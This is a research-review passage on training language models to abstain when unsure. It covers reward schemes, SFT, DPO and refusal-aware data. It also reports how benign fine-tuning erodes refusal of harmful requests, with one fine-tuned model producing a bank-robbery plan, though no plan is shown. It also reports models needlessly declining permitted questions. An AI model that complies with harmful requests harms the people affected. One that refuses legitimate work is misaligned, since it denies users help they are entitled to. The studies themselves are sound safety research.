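A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing when the reward for abstaining is −0.5. As expected, both models in the first row of trained models stopped abstaining. At the other end of the range, Granite abstained on everything. A model has trouble recovering from this because once all the attempts in a group abstain, they all score the same and $A_i$ is zero for each. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a reward that changes during training, also notes that learning halts when the scores within a group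 stop varying.

Qwen's results are weaker evidence for the method than they look. With a neutral reward of 0, it got as many questions wrong as before training and about ten points fewer right. With a reward of 0.3, its wrong and right answers both fell by 17 points, so training helped only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, however, so differences of a few points mean little.

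Jha and colleagues also tested whether SFT on abstentions before the reinforcement learning helps. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the targets with "I don't know". In the other, they followed R-Tuning and replaced the targets for questions the model had got wrong. On the medical questions, with $r=-0.25$, neither version improved Granite. The random version cut wrong answers by about 6 points and right answers by about 7, and the R-Tuning version changed almost nothing.

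On open-ended mathematics problems, SFT made a much larger difference. Granite initially abstained on these only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained.

| Training of Granite on mathematics | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the option to abstain | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only ($r=-0.25$) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
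| Random "I don't know" targets first ($r=-0.5$) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning targets first ($r=-0.5$) | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Jha and colleagues compare the random version with the untrained model and stress that it halved the wrong answers while losing only about 10 points of right ones. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 8 points fewer wrong answers but also 31 points fewer right ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly four times the reward for a right one. The R-Tuning version was worse than reinforcement learning alone on right answers and no better on wrong ones. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the share of "I don't know" replies, which had reached about 60% after the SFT stage, an increase that later training couldn't undo.

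The demonstrations therefore got the model to abstain occasionally, which the reward could not do because it can only reinforce abstentions that already occur. The demonstrated abstentions didn't have to be on the right questions for this to work. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also starts with SFT, on abstentions written by a larger model, and then uses reinforcement learning.

A reward that favours abstaining too strongly can also work if training limits how far the model's behaviour changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 1 for an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that reward alone, a model should never answer unless it is certain. But the training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, so it gains the most reward for the least change by keeping the answers it is confident in and abstaining on the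 rest. After this training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in one trivia set and 27.5% in a set of graduate-level science questions, mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

### When the reward pays only for right answers

Reinforcement learning by itself does not improve abstention and usually reduces it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. After training, all four abstained less on questions that have no answer. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. On most of the tests, the trained models abstained less than 10% of the time. The scoring argument explains this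 drop, because abstaining could never earn a point during training.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues tried replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. A language model, o3-mini, made these by, for instance, deleting a key figure or adding an impossible condition. Only "I don't know" earned a point on them. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, without and with these problems in training.

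| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to abstain, and 1% did little for any model.

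Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, but by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on AMC 23, a set of competition problems. The reward explains why hard problems might suffer most. On an answerable problem, a wrong answer and a needless abstention both earn 0. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and $q$ the model's chance of solving it if it isn't. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)q$, so the model should abstain when

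$$u>\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The model should abstain on a problem that it solves 90% of the time only if it estimates at least a 47% chance that something is missing. The threshold falls to 9% for a problem that it solves 10% of the time.

The jump on factual questions is striking because all the training problems were mathematical. But Shi and colleagues tested only factual questions without answers, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on that test. All the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. Some training labels were also wrong. In a sample checked by hand, about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable.

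### Pairs of completions

Preference training lies between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its data include bad completions, but only as the worse half of a pair. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reduces

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred completion to prompt $x$, $y^{-}$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before the training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ more strongly than the copy does.

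A preference pair might rank "I don't know" above an invented name when the model can't answer the question, and the right name above "I don't know" when it can. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference training in this way to reduce the over-refusal that SFT often leaves behind. The pairs mark an invented name as worse than an abstention, which SFT never does, but they don't show how much worse. The developer still sets the penalty by deciding which questions get which kind of pair. As *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) notes, the model generates nothing new during DPO, so it can't learn from mistakes that are missing from the pairs.

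Wei and colleagues compared these methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it retrieved documents with each question. They trained it on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others. The table gives the averages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8% |
| SFT on answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11% |
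| DPO, one round | 41.0% | 51.1% | 8% |
| DPO, three rounds with new pairs | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24% |
| DPO, four rounds with new pairs | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or not | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 37% |

One round of DPO beat SFT on answers alone but was no better than R-Tuning. Three rounds with new pairs each time were clearly better than either, but a fourth undid much of the gain. Bad completions therefore helped most when the developer kept replacing them with new ones, which makes DPO more like reinforcement learning.

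The three-outcome reward produced about as many right answers as the best DPO model and far fewer wrong ones. Rewarding only right answers produced the most right answers but eliminated abstention, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right one does good.

This is the most direct evidence that penalising wrong answers teaches a model more than demonstrations do, but the R-Tuning model was trained at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues replaced a target with "I don't know" only if the model had failed all 256 attempts at the question. The model was therefore trained to answer even questions it had got right only once in 256 tries, while the three-outcome reward favoured abstaining when the chance of being right was below 50%. The comparison score, right answers minus wrong ones, also favours a 50% threshold. Sorting the dataset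 at 50% might have closed some of the gap.

The threshold can't explain everything, because R-Tuning sometimes made a model too cautious as well. Without the retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 7B got 9.8% right and 11.3% wrong after R-Tuning, and 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong after three-outcome training. Three-outcome training nearly doubled the right answers with a similar number of mistakes, so in this case the reward improved the model's choice of when to abstain.

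### How often released models guess

Released models differ widely in how often they guess. One measure is the guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. On SimpleQA, this rate is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Wei and colleagues tested two other OpenAI models, since replaced by newer ones, on their four sets of factual questions. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B before and after training it with the three-outcome reward.

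| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67% | 33% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 28% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 29% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-outcome training | 51% | 21% | 43% |

The training lowered Llama's guessing rate without reducing its right answers. The released models differ in size and data as well as training method, so a penalty for wrong answers is only one possible explanation for the differences between them. The guessing rate doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that abstained on every question would score 0%.

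## What training on answers does to declining

Most models can decline to some extent before a developer fine-tunes them. Fine-tuning on answers alone can weaken that ability or train the model to guess, though for different reasons. The damage to abstention depends mostly on whether the model already knew the answers in the data. Refusal can weaken even when every answer is easy and harmless, and how much it weakens depends on the dataset, the model and, to some extent, chance.

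### Correct answers that teach guessing

In an April 2023 lecture, John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued that imitation is part of why language models make things up. Berkeley News presents the lecture as a podcast in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reports the example of a fine-tuning set that asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the right answer, *Solo*. A model that never stored the answer learns from such an example to guess.

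A more careful annotator would have written the same answer in this example. Annotators can't see what a model has stored, and a larger model that writes answers for a smaller one has no access to this either. The Decoder also gives the converse, that wrong targets can make a model withhold information. The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* makes the same point about imitation in general, that the learner becomes overconfident if the demonstrator has more information than it does, and underconfident if the demonstrator has less.

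Schulman's claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems' claim that good answers can't show a learner when to decline. If he is right, some good answers teach the learner to answer even when it shouldn't.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on factual questions that models had to answer from memory. Fine-tuning on facts the base model didn't know made it hallucinate more, but this doesn't show that the model learned to guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to forgetting, because learning new facts interferes with those already stored. On this account, the model gets questions wrong that it used to get right, and the remedy is to protect its old knowledge during training. If Schulman is right, the model is instead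 answering questions it never knew the answers to, and the remedy is to change the training targets.

### Replies that mirror the training targets

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model learns from an example it can't work out. Their hypothesis is that it learns a blind guess, which is the single distribution of replies that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

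$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a prompt and $s_i$ is its target. The guess $P$ doesn't depend on the prompt. In SFT, the best such guess matches the mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose the targets are letters in a four-option multiple-choice test, half of them B and half C. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives a loss of 0.69 per question, while spreading it evenly over all four letters gives 1.39.

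In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. For unfamiliar questions, the first model's target answers were spread evenly over A to D, while the second's were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

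The test on trivia questions is closer to real use. Kang and colleagues measured familiarity by sampling 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three models:

- With correct answers as the targets for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for the unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
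- With the same number of "I don't know" targets, but not matched to the unfamiliar questions, its behaviour didn't vary with familiarity.

The last model learned to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, just as a model would if it learned birthdays from writers who admit ignorance at random.

These results support Schulman's argument and the view that a developer must demonstrate when to decline. They also fit the view that wrong answers need a penalty. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options averaged −1.75. When abstaining scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when it scored 0, the model abstained. As with TruthRL's rewards, the model's behavior depended on whether abstaining scored better than guessing.

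If the blind-guess account is right, answer-only data train a model to guess only when they include questions it can't already answer. A model trained only on questions it could already answer might remain able to abstain, or it might still learn to answer every question.

### Keeping only what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) came close to building such a dataset in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,467 prompts and responses from a public collection of conversations and edited the responses to fit what one base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, sorts the separate claims within a response, whereas refusal-aware tuning sorts whole questions.

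A larger model, GPT-5-mini, first splits each response into single claims, about 18 on average. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or steps of reasoning, stay in. For each of the others, GPT-5-mini writes five questions that the claim would answer, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail and contradict the claim. The claim counts as known if

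$$\left|\{j: e_j\geq 1\}\right|\geq 2\quad\text{and}\quad\left|\{j: d_j\geq 1\}\right|\leq 2 .$$

A claim counts as known if at least two questions elicit it and at most two elicit a contradiction. Qwen3 met this standard for 79% of the claims that needed knowledge. GPT-5-mini rewrote each response to leave out the unknown claims. If too little remained, it replaced the response with a statement of insufficient information.

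One response said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. This is true, but the claim had to be removed because all ten of Qwen3's answers said 27%. Other decisions were less sensible. The claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 failed because the answers to three of the questions named the wrong city, even though nine of the ten answers gave the right year.

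The researchers asked the resulting model about 500 varied subjects, such as products and places, and for biographies of 500 people. They checked every claim in its answers against outside sources. The table compares it with standard SFT on the original responses and with two earlier methods. FLAME replaces the responses to factual prompts with the base model's own, and UNIT deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. (Becker and colleagues call the abstentions refusals.)

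| Training | Varied subjects: abstentions | True claims | Share true | Biographies: abstentions | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

After standard SFT, the model wrote 496 of the 500 biographies, and nearly two thirds of the claims in them were false. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. The Recall Rewrite model abstained on Jager and on 251 others.

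Most of those abstentions were justified. The standard model had answered on 248 of the 252 people, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Only its answer on the Brazilian president Lula was at least 70% true. The abstentions on varied subjects were less often justified. Eight of the 55 were on subjects where at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true, including the blood thinner Lovenox, where it got all 21 claims right.

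The model also lost many true claims, 24% of them on the varied subjects and 49% on the biographies. On the biographies, it made about 7,000 fewer false claims and 2,500 fewer true ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes. On the varied subjects, it made about 1,300 fewer false claims and 1,900 fewer true ones, which is an improvement only if a false claim does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good.

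### The same abstentions with different answers

Unlike the original data, the Recall Rewrite data left out unknown facts and included 302 abstentions. To separate the effects of these two changes, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. The sets differed only in the share of the answers' knowledge-dependent claims that Qwen3 already knew.

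| Known share of claims in the training answers | Abstentions on varied subjects | Abstentions on biographies | Share of biography claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4 | 39.1% |

About one in seven training targets in this experiment was an abstention, so it shows what happens when a model is trained on both answers and abstentions. If the training sets had contained only answers, it would have been the closest thing to a direct test of whether good answers alone can teach abstention. When the answers contained only unknown claims, the 302 examples of abstaining had almost no effect on the biographies. The model abstained four times, as often as after standard SFT.

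The blind-guess account predicts this. If every claim in the answers is known, most of the remaining unfamiliar examples have an abstention as their target, so the model abstains on unfamiliar people. If the answers consist of unknown claims, most unfamiliar examples have an invented-looking answer as their target. Forgetting could explain the false claims, but it less easily explains the drop in abstentions from 214 to 4. However, the experiment covers only one small model, and the answers with only unknown claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5.

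Other runs suggest that removing unknown facts from the training data is not enough alone to teach a model to decline. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 abstentions in the Recall Rewrite data, the model abstained on 32 varied subjects and 66 biographies, down from 55 and 252. They didn't test a version with no abstentions. The closest case is UNIT, which deletes doubtful claims and apparently adds no abstentions. It made answers more accurate, but the model abstained on only three of 500 biographies. The comparison isn't conclusive, because UNIT identifies unknown claims more crudely. But it does suggest that training on answers within a model's knowledge reduces guessing within an answer, while the model still needs examples of abstaining to learn to decline altogether.

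The standard model could decline in other circumstances. Half of the questions in UnknownBench are answerable, and the other half are unanswerable because the questions themselves are flawed. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained, then the share of answerable ones, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Why the question has no answer | Standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
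|---|---|---|
| It has a false premise | 57% / 12% | 64% / 23% |
| It asks about an invented concept | 44% / 12% | 66% / 27% |
| An invented word replaces a noun | 51% / 24% | 79% / 47% |

The standard model abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions but on fewer than 1% of the biographies. This fits the view that pretraining teaches a model to recognise faults a reader could spot in the prompt, but not gaps in its own knowledge. Much of Recall Rewrite's gain here came from abstaining more in general. The gap between the two rates widened by about 8 points on questions with invented concepts and about 5 on those with invented words, but narrowed by about 4 on those with false premises. The Recall Rewrite model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems.

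Training on bad completions changed abstention at least as much. Becker and colleagues ran the same tests on the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The model abstained on 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference training, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The final checkpoint also made slightly more true claims than the SFT checkpoint, whereas Recall Rewrite on the same base model produced 30% fewer true claims than standard SFT. This supports the view that training must penalize wrong answers, although the preferred completions may have included abstentions.

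### Harmless data and harmful requests

Llama 3.1 8B refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, it responds with a numbered plan. Nothing in Alpaca suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, the model still refuses.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, a November 2026 study, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers gave each model 288 harmful requests, and a judge model decided whether each response complied. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the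 138 versions.

How much training weakened refusal depended heavily on the dataset. In three runs on each of seven of the models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and training on Dolly, another set of general instructions, did so in 18. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 points for both. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, weakened refusal in 15 runs, with a median rise of 15 points. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, did so in three runs, all on one model, and a set of medical exam questions did so in none. The table shows the share of harmful requests that some of the models complied with.

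| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 64–68% | 22–25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 5–6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 19–29% | 24–36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

Training all the weights did more damage, bringing compliance to between 54% and 84% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 41% and 71% for Qwen3 8B across the three sets of instructions.

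The ranges in the table come from training each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. The three runs typically differed by 5 points, and by at most 26. For example, after training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3 14B complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. A developer who tests only one run could conclude that a dataset is safe when another run would show that it isn't.

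*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) also measured refusals of harmless prompts, which shows whether a model has become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just refuses less overall. After ordinary SFT on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B refused 81.0% of harmful prompts, down from 95.5%, and 7.3% of harmless ones, down from 19.8%. The gap between the two rates shrank by only 2 points, so most of the change was a general drop in refusing. The drop in needless refusals is useful, but the model also refused fewer harmful prompts. As in the larger study, the effect depended on the model and the data. Llama 3.2 3B still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca.

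These results count against relying on omissions in ordinary SFT, whose loss makes no use of Alpaca's silence about bank robbery.

It is less clear why general instructions do more damage than mathematics problems. The direct push against refusing should be small in both cases, because a chat model gives almost no probability to "I can't help with that" when someone asks for a recipe. One possible explanation is that SFT also trains a model to begin its replies the way the dataset does. Harmful requests are often worded like general instructions ("Provide a list of..."), so the habit of starting the task immediately may carry over to them more easily from general instructions than from mathematics problems.

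### What changes inside the model

A model that complies with harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and comply anyway. To find out which, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* trained probes on each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Retraining the probes would only have shown that the information was still somewhere in the model. The measure of separation is

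$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average probe scores for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within each kind. Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that survived.

At the last token of the request, all 138 versions kept 0.97 to 1.13 times the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one version that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The separation shrank a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that hands the turn to the assistant, where the model computes the first token of its reply. There, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 of the separation, and the others kept 0.87. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation it kept (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single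 model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

The near-perfect separation is partly due to the choice of requests, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. With requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the reply, so the two positions still differ clearly. But a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, and the researchers don't claim that the change before the reply causes the compliance.

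This is mixed evidence for the view that pretraining already teaches a model when to decline. As that view would predict, a model's ability to recognise harmful requests survives training on answers well. But the same training can break the link between recognising harm and refusing, so developers can't rely on data without examples of refusal to preserve it. The result is more encouraging for developers who would rather decide outside the model when to decline. A monitor that reads the end of the request would keep working after harmless fine-tuning, but developers would need labelled examples of harmful requests to build it.

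### Training on worked solutions

Models can also recognise a problem with a question and still not abstain, especially if they were trained to reason at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the chat models they were trained from. Both reasoning models had learned to reason through SFT on worked solutions written by other models, so their training was close to answer-only. Both abstained less than the original chat models, even on mathematics and science questions with necessary information removed. One often made up the missing information, although its accuracy on answerable questions had improved.

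As that model's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed level or fell. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

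Ordinary post-training had more varied effects. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, a series of models with public checkpoints, from its Llama 3.1 base through each stage of training. SFT and preference training mostly increased proper abstention, for example on questions with false premises. But on questions that omit a necessary detail, such as a request for a dog's dose that doesn't give its weight, abstention fell sharply during SFT. The researchers suggest this may be because the data contained few such prompts, which would support the view that each kind of declining needs its own demonstrations. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and following instructions, lowered abstention, as rewarding only correct answers did in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

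## How far demonstrated declining spreads

A developer can demonstrate declining on only a tiny fraction of the prompts that call for it, so the model must generalise to the rest. It might learn a broad rule, such as declining whenever it has no support for an answer, or decline only prompts that resemble the ones shown. The evidence so far is mixed. Zhang and colleagues describe declining as a skill that carries over to new tasks, but SFT made Tülu 3 abstain more on questions with false premises and less on questions with a missing detail.

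### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a model that learns to abstain on one kind of error also abstains on another. A model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. The researchers call this an associated error. If the sentence is about Brenda Johnston, whom the model knows nothing about, it may guess "Portland", which they call an unassociated error.

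They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts of this form. To sort its wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later words and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. The model produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

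The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of the model. Each learned from 1,000 correct facts with their original answers and 1,000 prompts that the model had got wrong, paired with refusals based on ten templates. The errors were all unassociated for one copy and all associated for the other. The test used 200 new prompts of each type.

The copy trained on unassociated errors abstained on 82% of new prompts with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors, and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. The last two rates are almost equal, so this copy became more cautious about associated errors without learning to tell them from facts. The copy trained on associated errors did poorly even on new prompts with associated errors, abstaining on 33% of them, and it abstained on 23.5% of those with unassociated errors.

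Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that the model recalls "Chicago" from what it has stored about Obama, just as it recalls a correct fact, so the two answers look alike internally. Their best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probes had learned from graded answers, so grades alone may not solve the problem. Cho and colleagues' probes did better on common misconceptions, but in that study the model read answers that the researchers had supplied.

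Some of the needless abstentions may come from how the researchers sorted the errors. The cutoff is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it too, and these may resemble the unassociated errors that the first copy learned to decline.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, the original model answered 52% of prompts correctly, made associated errors on 14% and made unassociated errors on 34%. If the first copy's abstention rates held for these subjects, it would avoid 32 wrong answers per 100 prompts and lose 15 right ones. Ten of the 16 remaining wrong answers would be associated errors.

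### New topics and new reasons

A company that deploys a shopping assistant may want it to decline everything unrelated to shopping. The assistant then has far more prompts to decline than to answer, so the company depends heavily on generalisation. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tried several ways of restricting models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT, they trained the models to give ordinary answers on permitted tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that." on the others. When sentiment analysis was the only permitted task, SFT worked better if the declined examples covered many kinds of task than if they covered few.

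They also trained Mistral 7B to permit several kinds of task at once. In one set-up, the model was meant to answer six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and the declined examples came from mathematics and program execution. The other set-up swapped these two groups. The table gives the share of requests the model declined, first for the kinds of task it had seen declined, then for kinds that did not appear in training.

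| Method | Language tasks permitted | Mathematics and programs permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 70% / 42% | 33% / 28% |
| SFT | 95% / 28% | 99% / 52% |
| DPO | 100% / 54% | 100% / 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% / 79% | 100% / 96% |
| Probe | 100% / 91% | 100% / 93% |

After SFT, the model declined nearly all requests of the kinds that the demonstrations showed being declined. But in the first set-up it declined only 28% of requests of new kinds, even though its prompt said to answer only the permitted tasks. The untrained model declined more of them with that instruction alone. The demonstrations seem to have narrowed "decline everything else" to something like "decline mathematics", although the rates varied widely around these averages. The trained model mostly answered anything that the declined examples didn't cover, which is nearly the opposite of learning theory's closure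 rule of declining anything that the answered examples don't cover.

The other methods learned from the same prompts and generalised further, so the prompts contained information that SFT didn't use. Circuit Breakers trains a model to change its internal activity on the prompts it should decline, which disrupts its usual answer. The probe decides whether the model should answer. But Circuit Breakers declined 10% to 16% of permitted requests and the probe 4% to 19%, while SFT declined at most 1%. DPO declined only 1%, but it scored 0.21 on the permitted language tasks, against 0.46 for SFT.

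In these experiments, a new kind of task was also a new topic. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) separates the topic from the reason for declining. Vision-language models answer questions about images, often even when the image is missing or wrong. For example, one model, given a completely black image and a question about a colon, described where the colon was most prominent.

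The researchers took 3,000 questions and paired each with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. For the last three, the target response was that the question couldn't be answered from the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on different parts of this set. The table shows how often each version answered as though a black or wrong image supported the question, and how often it needlessly declined with the right image.

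| Images in training | Black image | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | Needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right and wrong, same domain | 62% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| Right and wrong, other domain | 68% | 48% | 8% | 3% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
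| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The second row directly tests answer-only data. Training on right images alone raised the overall rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%, although every training answer was correct and supported by its image. Adding black images to the training data fixed the problem for black images but had almost no effect for wrong ones. The model had learned to decline when the image was black, rather than whenever the image didn't support an answer.

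Ordinary abstentions didn't help much either. In another version, Ahmed and colleagues kept the right image but paired it with unanswerable questions, and worded the refusals the same way. The model still gave unsupported answers on 77% of black and wrong images.

Declining did spread to new subjects. The researchers removed each of the ten domains from training in turn and tested the model on the missing one. It gave unsupported answers 9.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a version trained on all ten domains with an extra training stage. So the model could apply a reason for declining that it had seen in training to a new subject, but it often failed to infer a new reason.

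Some results suggest that the models learned a broader rule. Training on both kinds of wrong image cut unsupported answers to 22% on black images, which were not in the training data. Part of this drop came from declining more often in general, since the same model needlessly declined 26% of questions with the right image. The version trained on all four kinds also declined more often as the researchers blurred the right image, from 22% to 75%, which is sensible if the blur hides the relevant detail.

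A language model judged these answers, and a check by human annotators found that it overcounted unsupported ones. The differences between the training sets are too large for this overcounting to explain easily. The rate of needless declining is less certain, because it ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of the researchers' full method on the same model.

### Whether refusal and abstention are one skill

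If a model uses the same internal process to refuse harmful requests and to admit ignorance, demonstrations of one might teach the other. Two studies from November 2026 looked for such a process with the method that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. It takes the difference in average activity between prompts the model should decline, $D^{+}$, and prompts it should answer, $D^{-}$:

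$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{q\in D^{+}}\mathbf{x}(q)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{q\in D^{-}}\mathbf{x}(q).$$

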